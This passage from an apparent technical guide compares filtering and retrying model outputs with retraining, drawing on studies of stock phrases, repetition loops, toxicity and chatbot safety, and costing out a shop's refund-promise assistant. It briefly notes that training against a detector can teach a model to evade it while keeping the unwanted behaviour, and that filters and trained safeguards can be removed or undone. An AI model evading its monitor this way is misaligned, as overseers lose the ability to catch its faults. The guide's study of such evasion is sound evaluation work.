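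DPO's poor result also depended partly on its settings. The main experiment used β = 0.1. With β = 1.0 and a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO reduced writing quality by less than 1% but removed only 74.7% of the phrases, while FTPO removed 94.4%. FTPO worked less well on Llama-3.3-70B, which tended to repeat itself during training. The researchers therefore trained only the model's output layer, which removed 66% of the phrases.

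All the methods started from the same model, and the researchers tested them on the same lists and prompts. However, language models judged all the writing, and no human readers checked their scores. The suppression rate also counts only listed phrases, so a model that replaced every listed cliché with an unlisted one would get a perfect score. The researchers' software can run further rounds to catch overused phrases that emerge after the first ban.

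The shop can't expect the same results with refund promises. The sampler could find every banned phrase because the list defined the fault, but a customer can read a promise into too many sentences to list. FTPO also requires the fault to start at an identifiable token. "The full amount" could begin a promise or an explanation of the returns policy, so making those words less probable would harm good replies too.

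### Loops in a production system

Repetition loops are also easy to recognise once they have run for a while, but harder to compare across methods because changing the decoder can prevent them without a detector. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, Wang, Zou and Min (2025) tested two decoder changes and DPO on a system that explains banking software. All three work at Shenzhen Sunline Tech and present the study as first-hand production experience.

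The system reads program code, writes out its business rules, lists which parts of the program call which, and produces code for flowcharts. With greedy decoding, it got stuck repeating similar business rules, the name of one function, or the line that closes a branch in a flowchart. A normal run took about 28 minutes. In one deployment, 8 of 10 runs stalled and took 100 to 160 minutes. In another, 3 of 4 runs stalled and took 40 to 70 minutes.

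One remedy was beam search, which extends several unfinished texts in parallel. At each step, it keeps those with the highest total probability, so one text can get stuck in a loop without the others doing so. The researchers kept five texts and tested beam search with and without early stopping, which ends the search as soon as five complete texts exist. Another remedy was a presence penalty of 1.2.

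For DPO, they paired correct outputs with bad ones that repeated a line 2, 4, 8 or 16 extra times. They first varied the original examples so that the model would learn to avoid the pattern instead of memorising particular cases.

| Remedy | Fault | Size of test | Repetition before | Repetition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search with early stopping | All three | 20 runs | 77.3% of 22 runs | 0% |
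| Beam search without early stopping | All three | 10 runs | 77.3% of 22 runs | 60% |
| Presence penalty | Business rules | 30 cases | 13% to 30% | 0% |
| DPO | Business rules | 30 cases | 13% to 30% | 0% |
| DPO | Function names | 25 cases | 60% | 2% |
| DPO | Flowchart lines | 28 cases | 45% | 0% |

The presence penalty did not work on the other two faults. This agrees with Chen and Wang's finding that the penalty stops growing while a loop continues to strengthen. A penalty of 1.2 raised human ratings of the business rules by 2%, but a penalty of 2.0 lowered them by 5%.

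DPO training reduced looping more when the examples contained long repetitions rather than short ones. After training only on examples with two repetitions, 5% to 8% of outputs still looped, while examples with eight or sixteen worked as well as the full mixture. A developer who builds pairs from real logs should therefore include loops that ran for some time before the system stopped them.

DPO took 16.8 GPU-hours for the business rules, 15.2 for the function names and 18.0 for the flowcharts, or 50 in total. Beam search needed no training but used about five times as much cache memory. Wang and colleagues report that it lengthened a normal run by 18.6%, from 28.0 to 33.2 minutes. If each run uses one GPU similar to those used for training, the extra 5.2 minutes would add up to 50 GPU-hours after about 580 runs. After that, DPO would use less GPU time overall. This comparison leaves out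 the work of preparing the training examples.

That estimate is rough because the paper's figures aren't fully consistent. Its main results give an average of 27.8 minutes for runs with beam search, which would mean no slowdown. The 2% that remained after DPO would be half a case out of 25. The samples are also small, so even with no loops in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%.

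The results also do not show whether beam search or DPO works better. The researchers tested beam search on whole runs, each with many calls to the model, but tested DPO on individual cases of one fault. Their DPO tables include repetition rates and training costs but not accuracy, so the retrained model might have stopped repeating itself but become worse at reading code. The researchers wanted the same output every time, so they avoided random sampling and could not test the simplest alternative, which is to stop the loop and sample again.

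### Loops in transcribed documents

*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives much better evidence on how DPO affects loops, although it does not test filtering. The researchers trained five open models to transcribe images of pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. All four researchers work at Dharma-AI, which makes the resulting models, and they designed the benchmark on which those models came first.

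The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on 39,680 pages. For the DPO stage, they gathered five transcriptions of each of 23,726 pages, four from models they had already trained plus the reference text. A large Qwen model scored every transcription for completeness, accuracy, formatting and structure. From these scores they selected 49,170 pairs, keeping looped transcriptions as the worse answers wherever they could.

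The test set contained 496 other pages. The researchers counted a transcription as a loop if it reached the token limit and contained repeated passages. They scored quality from 0 to 1 by how closely the transcription matched the correct text.

| Model | Loops, original | Loops after SFT | Loops after SFT and DPO | Quality after SFT | Quality after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% | 0.928 | 0.927 |
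| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% | 0.640 | 0.654 |

One page out of 496 is 0.20%, so the largest relative reduction, 87.6% for Nanonets-OCR2-3B, is a drop from eight pages to one. For olmOCR-2-7B, loops fell from five pages to two (three according to another table in the paper), a difference that chance could easily produce. Gemma's drop from 80 pages to 20 is much more convincing. For the other four models combined, loops fell from 37 pages to 15, so the overall effect is probably real even where the result for one model is uncertain.

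Supervised fine-tuning alone was less reliable. Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped on 16 pages after fine-tuning, up from 3, and Gemma looped on 52% of pages after fine-tuning with LoRA, up from 34%. DPO then reduced loops in every model, but it also lowered the quality of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's transcriptions. The preference pairs rewarded better transcription in general as well as the absence of loops, so the experiment can't show how much the looped examples contributed.

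Cardoso and colleagues also measured how much loops slow a busy server. They ran up to 30 requests at a time through Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of documents. They estimated that if each looping request had taken only as long as an average normal one, the total time would have fallen by 10%, 4% and 42% on the three sets. Normal requests took between 15% and 71% longer on average while a loop was running. Part of that gap may be a selection effect, since a long request is more likely than a short one to overlap with a loop. But loops occupy memory that other requests need, so a system that lets every loop reach the token limit before retrying can delay other users too.

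These measurements give more reason to stop loops early, which a filter can do without retraining the model. After supervised fine-tuning, Nanonets-OCR2-3B looped on 8 of 496 pages. Stopping those eight and sampling again would take little computation, while the DPO stage used eight H200 GPUs to prepare the data and four to train. Adding DPO reduced the average time per page from 1.76 to 1.67 seconds for this model and left it almost unchanged for olmOCR-2-7B. Over millions of pages, training could save more computation than it uses, but a user with a few hundred documents would do better to retry.

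### Toxic text and chatbot safety

The first direct comparisons concerned insults, slurs and other offensive text. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways to make Facebook's BlenderBot safer. The chatbot had 2.7 billion weights and was trained on 1.5 billion examples of Reddit discussion, which included plenty of abuse.

The filter was a classifier that checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flagged either one, the system sent a fixed reply or proposed a new topic from a list of 1,087 safe ones. It never had the model generate another reply. To make the classifier harder to fool, the researchers paid people to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. They collected 5,784 conversations with nearly 79,000 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and people wrote two thirds of those while the chatbots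 wrote the rest.

For retraining, they tried two ways of removing offensive text from the data. One deleted individual examples that the classifier flagged. The other deleted everything by any author with more than 12% of their posts flagged. They warned that a model trained only on clean text might not be able to respond well to abuse and might copy it from the user's message. So they also developed "baked-in" safety, which keeps conversations with offensive content in the training data but replaces the target reply with a safe one.

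Xu and colleagues found that the baked-in model, without a separate filter, was safer than existing chatbots and about as engaging. They also argued for retraining on the grounds that anyone who downloads a model can remove an external filter, which is still true of open models. But developers can improve a filter without changing the model.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, came closest to the comparison the shop needs. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a large collection of web text, then trained others from scratch after removing the documents that a toxicity detector scored highest. Three versions of the filter kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Each model took about five days to train on 128 TPU cores.

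They also tested a retry loop. The system generated up to four continuations of a prompt and delivered the first one that scored below a strict toxicity threshold, or the lowest-scoring one if all four failed. The table shows how often at least one of 25 delivered continuations was toxic.

| System | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87% | 44% | 16% |
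| Training data filtered, 85% kept | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Training data filtered, 57% kept | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| Training data filtered, 22% kept | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Original model with retries | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| 85% of data kept, with retries | 16% | 2% | 1% |
| 22% of data kept, with retries | 8% | 1% | 1% |

Retries on the original model did better than even the strictest filtering of the training data, and combining the two did better than either alone. The researchers added the retries to each trained model without adjusting one to the other. In Boundary Guidance, by contrast, Ball and Haupt train a model to suit its filter.

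The models had the same design and number of training steps, and all the systems received the same prompts. Perspective API, the detector that cleaned the training data, also scored the final outputs, while the retry loop used a different detector. The scoring should therefore have favoured retraining, if anything, which makes the advantage of retries more credible.

The experiment used a 1.4-billion-weight model that only continued text and had no training in how to answer people, which is unusual by present standards. It also did not include supervised fine-tuning or preference training on good answers. The retry loop used up to four times as much computation per output, and this extra computation grows with traffic, while the computation needed for training does not.

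Human ratings confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity. But after the strong methods had removed most toxic text, the automatic detector still flagged outputs that people often did not consider toxic. Lowering the detector's score further at that point may do little for users.

Welbl and colleagues found that reducing toxicity also made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) similarly reports that detoxification reduced output quality when the prompt was in African-American English. This happens because such dialects and mentions of minority identities often occur alongside abuse in the detectors' training data, so a detector can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity.

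Either method can introduce this bias. If a biased detector selects the training data, the model is trained on fewer harmless examples of the dialect, and if the same detector checks outputs, it rejects more harmless replies in that dialect. The shop should compare false alarms and reply quality across groups of customers, because an average over all customers could hide the difference.

In 2022, two laboratories compared filtering with reinforcement learning in conversational assistants. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic asked people to attack several versions of a model. One version used rejection sampling, which drew several answers and kept those that a preference model ranked least harmful. Another was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The version with rejection sampling was the hardest to attack, but often because it avoided answering. With reinforcement learning,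 larger models were harder to attack than smaller ones.

Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested reranking, a form of best-of-N, on their assistant Sparrow, with and without reinforcement learning. Sparrow did best with reranking and reinforcement learning together. Reranking chooses among several answers, so these results support that approach more directly than they support rejecting answers below a threshold.

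*UniDetox* (2025) describes a method that uses GPT-2 XL to produce a small set of text, then trains other models on it to make them less toxic. On three models with about 7 billion weights each, it worked better than steering each token during generation or adding a safety instruction to the prompt. The instruction had little effect on toxicity and made the output much less varied.

In a control from the same experiment, training on ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL also made the other models less toxic, so some of the improvement may not depend on the special training text.

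### The results side by side

The percentages in the table can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the studies counted different things. None of the studies gave filtering and retraining the same total computing budget, so a method may have a lower failure rate only because it used more computation.

| Study | Fault | Acting on outputs | Retraining | Main limit on the comparison |
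|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paech and colleagues | Listed stock phrases in Gemma-3-12B | Sampler removed 100% | FTPO removed 83% to 92%, DPO 81% to 82% | An exact detector, and no human judges |
| Wang and colleagues | Three kinds of loop in one system | Beam search with early stopping cut stalled runs from 77% to 0% | DPO cut looping cases from 13–60% to 0–2% | Whole runs for one method, single cases for the other |
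| Cardoso and colleagues | Loops in page transcriptions by five models | Not tested | DPO cut loops from 1.0–16.1% to 0.2–4.0% | No filtering, and few loops in four of the models |
| Xu and colleagues | Offensive chatbot replies | Fixed reply or change of subject | Baked-in model safer than existing chatbots without a filter | No second attempt after a rejection |
| Welbl and colleagues | Toxic continuations of toxic prompts | Retries cut the rate from 87% to 31% | Filtering the training data cut it to 41% at best | A small model with no training as an assistant |
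| Ganguli and colleagues | Harmful answers under attack | Rejection sampling was hardest to attack | Reinforcement learning helped more in larger models | Many evasive answers from rejection sampling |
| Glaese and colleagues | Broken rules and unhelpful answers | Reranking helped | Reinforcement learning helped, and the combination did best | Reranking has no rejection threshold |
| *UniDetox* | Toxic text from three models | Steering gave mixed results | Training on distilled text did best | No retries |

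## Choosing one method or combining them

The experiments show that both methods can work, but none used the shop's model, customers or costs. To choose, the developer has to answer nine questions about the product.

| Question | Answer that favours filtering and retrying | Answer that favours retraining |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the output bad? | In a small share of replies | So often that the system discards much of what it generates |
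| Do failures cluster on certain prompts? | No, so a second attempt usually succeeds | Yes, so a second attempt usually fails too |
| How much harm does one miss do? | Little | A lot, in which case the developer should keep the filter as well |
| How good is the detector? | It misses few bad replies and flags few good ones | It makes many errors, but people can label replies reliably |
| Can the developer change the weights? | No | Yes |
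| How soon must the fault stop? | Today | By the next release |
| Can users wait? | Yes, for a check and sometimes for a second reply | No |
| How often does the rule change? | Every few weeks | Rarely |
| Will anyone run the model without its filter? | No | Yes |

Two of these answers can each determine the method. A developer who can't change the weights has to filter, while one who publishes the weights has to retrain, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to control AI systems while they run, rates output filtering as ready for use when the company deploying the model cooperates, but inadequate against someone who fine-tunes the model. Retraining isn't guaranteed to work against that person either, because fine-tuning can also undo safeguards added by training.

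Retries usually delay users more than checks do. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system whose guard model answers with a single token. The median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, depending on the load, and 90% of calls finished within about 60 milliseconds. If the shop's assistant writes 800 tokens at 100 tokens per second, a second attempt adds eight seconds. The 6.4% of customers whose first reply fails the check would notice that delay, and it would make retries nearly unusable in a voice assistant.

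When the returns policy changes, a retrained assistant may keep following the old one until the next training run, while the developer can edit a judge's prompt the same day. Even a trained classifier may not need retraining each time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a small layer around an existing safety classifier to estimate when the classifier's verdicts match the deployer's policy. In the paper's tests, the layer caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that a classifier had missed. The maintenance routine updates this layer first, and fine-tunes the classifier only if the update doesn't succeed with a fixed number of labels.

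### When training pays for itself

Retraining has a cost at the start, while retries cost something on every request. The mean number of discarded attempts per delivered reply is 1/a − 1, where a is the acceptance probability. If one generation costs c, then:

break-even number of requests = training cost / (c × (1/a − 1))

If c is $0.002 and training costs $2,000, retries at the shop's a of 0.936 cost about $0.00014 per request. Training then pays for itself after about 14.6 million requests, or four years at 10,000 requests a day. At a = 0.5, training pays for itself after 1 million requests, or 100 days.

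These figures overstate the benefit of retraining because they assume that the new model never needs a retry. If training reduces refund promises from 5% to 1% of replies, the detector still flags 2% of good replies by mistake, and a rises only to 0.971. The break-even point then moves to about 26 million requests.

If the developer keeps the detector, they also keep paying for it. At $0.50 per thousand checks, the shop pays about $0.00053 per request for checking, roughly four times what it pays for the extra generations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The newer version screens every exchange with a classifier that uses little computation and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. It flagged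 0.05% of traffic and used a fortieth of the computation of an intermediate design.

However, computation is rarely the main cost. If each retry costs the shop 10 cents, including the cost of the customer's wait, the break-even point falls from 14.6 million requests to about 290,000, or 29 days of requests. The formula also leaves out missed promises, which can matter even more.

### Filtering first, then training on what the filter catches

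A developer who can change the weights often does best to use both methods, in this order:

1. Put the filter in place with one attempt per request and a fallback, since nobody knows yet whether failures cluster.
2. Log every attempt, including the rejected ones.
3. Have people label a sample of the rejected replies and a sample of those that passed.
4. Retrain the model on corrected replies, together with near-misses that it should keep producing.
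5. Measure the new base rate with the filter off, on all requests and on the hard ones separately.
6. Set the threshold and the number of attempts again for the new model.
7. Keep the filter for the bad replies that remain, and use its log for the next round of training.

The filter reduces harm from the first day and collects training data while it runs. Paech and colleagues similarly used the records of their phrase-blocking sampler as training data. In the goblin case, OpenAI combined a prompt instruction with changes to training.

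The third step needs a human check because about 30% of the shop's rejected replies are false alarms. If people label 1,000 rejections, they should find about 700 real promises to correct and 300 good replies, which are useful as near-misses. Training on all 1,000 as bad examples would teach the assistant to avoid approved refunds.

The promises that the detector misses are in the replies that pass the filter, not in the rejected ones. If almost all of these missed promises go to customers with late parcels, people can find them without reading thousands of ordinary replies. In the hard-and-easy example, about 72 first replies to such customers pass the filter each day, few enough for one person to label, and 48 of them contain a promise.

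Traffic can also change between rounds of training, for example after a sale that brings in many first-time customers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes an alarm that compares recent detector scores with earlier ones. The alarm needs no labels, but it shows only that something has changed. The automatic correction that the paper tested after the alarm often failed, so the shop should respond to an alarm by labelling new replies.

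### Why the detector needs new tests after retraining

A threshold that suited the old model may not suit the new one. The clearest evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of public models and repeated two of the tests on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

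The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. It fell by more than half in one comparison, but there the probe caught only 36.5% of harmful prompts after the update, down from 73.8%.

AUROC, a common quality measure, changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison, too little to signal a problem. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, so it depends only on ranking. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more harmless texts cross the threshold.

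Shire and Kim suggest a check that uses only stored harmless prompts. The developer scores them with the old and new models and calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each set of scores. For a threshold T, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is:

ratio = Q((T − μ_new) / σ_new) / Q((T − μ_old) / σ_old)

Here Q(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts is about 2.33 standard deviations above the old mean. If the update raises the mean by one standard deviation, the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean and flags about 9%. Across different layers of the models in the first group of updates, this check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 2%. This check also passed 90% of the other cases.

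Recalibrating the probe's threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target in the first group of updates. The developer still needs labelled harmful texts to measure how many the probe now catches.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, describe a much worse failure. When they added small random or directed changes to a model's internal representations, the AUROC of a toxicity classifier that read them fell from about 85% to 50%, no better than chance. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, so a developer who monitored confidence might have missed the failure. However, these changes only simulated model updates, and the researchers acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. In Shire and Kim's real updates, ranking barely changed. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary retraining,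 although the advice to test a detector for each model version still holds.

Retraining the model changes which replies the shop's detector has to score, but not the score of a given reply, because the detector's input is the text. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* compared guards on answers from ten models. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 60.0 on one model's answers and 91.2 on another's. Part of that gap may come from different shares of harmful answers, which affect F1. The guards also date from 2024.

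Successful training makes bad replies for the new test harder to find. If 1% of random replies contain a promise, the shop needs about 20,000 random replies to collect 200 that do. If 15% of replies to hard prompts still contain one, it needs only about 1,300 of those replies.

### Training a model to suit its filter

A developer can also use the filter during training, most simply by giving the model a point for each reply that passes and nothing for each rejection. Ball and Haupt argue that this tends to produce borderline replies. If the threshold is 0.5, a reply that scores 0.49 gets the same reward as one that scores 0.01, so training doesn't push scores any lower once replies pass. For the shop, "The full amount is on its way" might become "You should see your money soon", with a score of 0.48. Near the threshold, a small error in the score can block a good reply or deliver a bad one.

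Their theorem states when borderline replies are the worst ones for the whole system. Let t be the detector's score and τ the threshold. U_pass(t) is the average value of delivering a reply with that score, and U_reject(t) is the average value of rejecting it. The theorem assumes that:

- U_pass never rises as the score rises.
- U_reject never falls as the score rises.
- The threshold is optimal, so the two values are equal at τ.

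Below the threshold, the system delivers the reply. The assumptions then give:

U_pass(t) ≥ U_pass(τ) = U_reject(τ) ≥ U_reject(t)

Delivery is therefore the better choice below the threshold τ, and its value there is at least as high as at τ. The same argument, with delivery and rejection swapped, applies above τ. So the system's value, U(t) = max(U_pass(t), U_reject(t)), is lowest at τ and never falls as the score moves away from it.

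The shop's costs show that "never falls" is a weak guarantee. Suppose the score, t, is the true probability that a reply contains a promise. Delivering the reply then costs $30 × t on average, and transferring the customer costs $3, so the best threshold is 10%. The system's expected cost rises from zero at t = 0 to $3 at t = 10% and stays at $3 for every higher score. A blatant promise therefore costs the shop as much as a borderline one, and only replies that score below 10% save money compared with a transfer.

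The theorem suggests a reward for distance from the threshold. Ball and Haupt call the method Boundary Guidance, and its reward for a reply y to a prompt x is:

R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|

The first term is a reward model's rating of how good the reply is. The second is the distance of the reply's score from 0.5, which is 0.02 for a score of 0.48, 0.42 for 0.08 and 0.41 for 0.91. This distance is about the same for a clear refund promise as for a clearly good reply, so the first term has to distinguish them.

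They used Llama Guard 2 as the detector and trained four models with GRPO. This form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to each prompt, eight in this case, and favours those with above-average rewards. Training moved scores away from the threshold as intended. On attempts to trick Qwen2.5-7B into giving harmful answers, the share of scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%.

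The table gives GPT-4.1's ratings of the whole system, with the filter on. Helpfulness runs from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3.

| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

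Harmfulness fell in every model. The gains in helpfulness were statistically significant for the smallest model and for Gemma, and the loss for the largest was not significant. On openly harmful questions, helpfulness fell by 0.18 to 0.33 points in the three larger models, which partly offset gains on other prompts.

Whether the distance term caused the improvement is less clear. Ball and Haupt also trained each model with the reward model alone, leaving out the distance term. Qwen2.5-7B's results barely changed. Qwen2.5-14B was about as harmful and more helpful without the term. Only Gemma was clearly less harmful with it, scoring 0.04 compared with 0.11 without it. Ball and Haupt didn't train any model solely to avoid rejection, so their experiments don't test the claim that such training produces borderline replies.

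Using the distance term alone worked for the three larger models but not for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which began to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40. Weak detectors caused a similar problem. With ShieldGemma, a detector with 2 billion weights, Qwen2.5-7B became less harmful, but its helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

Another variant tried to make bad replies easier for the filter to catch by rewarding the model, on harmful prompts, for answers that the detector scored as more unsafe. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models because the filter still missed some of these answers. The number of blocked replies from Qwen2.5-14B rose from 33 to 305. The shop should not train its assistant to make clearer promises so that the filter can catch them, particularly since each rejection requires a transfer or another attempt.

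The study has other limits. Answers stopped at 96 tokens, too short for a long explanation that turns harmful near the end. Ball and Haupt ran each training setup only once. They used models to judge the answers, and the results depended partly on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash found that training with the distance term alone lowered helpfulness in the three smaller models, although harmfulness still fell in all four. The filter in the final test was also the detector used in training, so the benefit might not hold with a different filter.

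The shop could try Boundary Guidance if many of its replies score near the threshold. Ordinary preference training on corrected replies is a better first step because it doesn't require a reward for replies that are easy to classify.

### A separate detector for evaluation

Heavy training against a detector can teach a model to evade the detector while keeping the unwanted behaviour. The developer should therefore have a second detector that isn't used in training at all, whether to select data, score replies or decide when to stop.

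The second detector should also work differently from the first, because two classifiers trained on the same labels would probably miss many of the same promises. If the shop filters with a trained classifier, it could evaluate with a judge model that reads the returns policy and the order record. Ball and Haupt, for example, trained with Llama Guard and evaluated with GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

The developer runs both detectors on replies from the old model and the new one. Suppose the training detector flags promises in 5% of the old model's replies and 0.5% of the new model's, while the evaluation detector flags 5% and 3%. The detectors may simply have different error rates, so people should read the replies that only one of them flags before the developer releases the model. A developer who uses the evaluation detector to choose the best of twenty training runs has begun to train against it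 too, and needs fresh human labels for the final test.

### The refund promises

The shop with 500 hard requests a day can train its model and does not plan to publish the weights. As before, a missed promise costs $30, a transfer to a person costs $3 and a retry costs 10 cents. We assume that training on human-labelled replies reduces the rate on hard prompts from 95% to 15% and leaves the rate on easy ones unchanged, so the overall base rate falls to 1%. We also assume that the detector works as well on the new model as on the old one.

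| System | Promises delivered per day | Transfers per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no filter | 500 | 0 | $15,000 |
| Old model, filter, one attempt | 50 | 640 | $3,420 |
| New model, no filter | 100 | 0 | $3,000 |
| New model, filter, one attempt | 10 | 288 | $1,160 |
| New model, filter, up to three attempts | 11 | 2 | $375 |
| New model, stricter filter, up to three attempts | 2 | 16 | $245 |

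The stricter filter, described earlier, catches 98% of promises and mistakenly flags 10% of good replies. It is worth using with the new model because most rejected replies are now good.

Retraining also makes a second attempt profitable, where it lost money with the old model, once the failure rate on hard prompts falls below about 80%.

The shop should install the filter today with one attempt and transfer every rejected request to a person. If it can recognise the hard requests in advance, it should send them directly to a person, for about $1,600 a day. Meanwhile, people should label replies for training. After a successful round of training, the shop should switch to the stricter filter with three attempts.

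The option in the last row of the table costs about $1,350 a day less than sending hard requests to people. Training would pay for itself in two days if it cost $2,000 and in about two weeks if it cost $20,000. The least certain figure is the assumed 15% rate on hard prompts after training. If training reduced that rate only to 50%, the original filter with two attempts would cost about $1,550 a day, hardly less than sending those requests to people. The shop should therefore measure the new rate before it stops transferring hard prompts to people.

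### A report generator that loops

A second company uses an open model to write 2,000 account reports a month overnight. With greedy decoding, 200 of them repeat the same rows until they reach the token limit. The 250 reports with more than forty rows account for 160 of these, so long reports loop 64% of the time and the others 2.3%. A late report is inconvenient but does little harm.

A simple program can recognise these loops almost without error so, unlike with refund promises, allowing more attempts doesn't let more bad reports through. The company can allow three attempts, using random sampling for the retries. But if each retry is as likely to fail as the first attempt, about 66 long reports a month will still fail all three times.

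The company should have its code request ten rows at a time and join the parts. If each part loops as rarely as a short report, all three attempts would fail for only about one part in 84,000. Another model can write any part that fails all three times.

Retraining would be a poor investment here. Suppose a normal report costs $0.002 and a loop that reaches the limit costs $0.02. With a = 0.9, the system discards an average of 0.11 attempts per delivered report, so retries add about $0.0022 to the cost of each report. A $2,000 training run would pay for itself after about 900,000 reports, which would take more than 37 years. If the program stops loops early, at a cost of $0.001 each, the break-even point rises to about 18 million reports. The decision is therefore to stop loops early and split long reports, without retraining the model.

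Wang and colleagues had good reasons to try training for their banking system. Loops stalled most batch runs, and they couldn't use random retries because the outputs had to be identical. They warn that new kinds of loop may require more training.

They also found that one program in their system was not passing the decoding settings on to the next. The second company should check that its new sampling settings reach the decoder before concluding that they don't work. If parts of ten rows still loop often with those settings, training on the logged loops becomes worthwhile.
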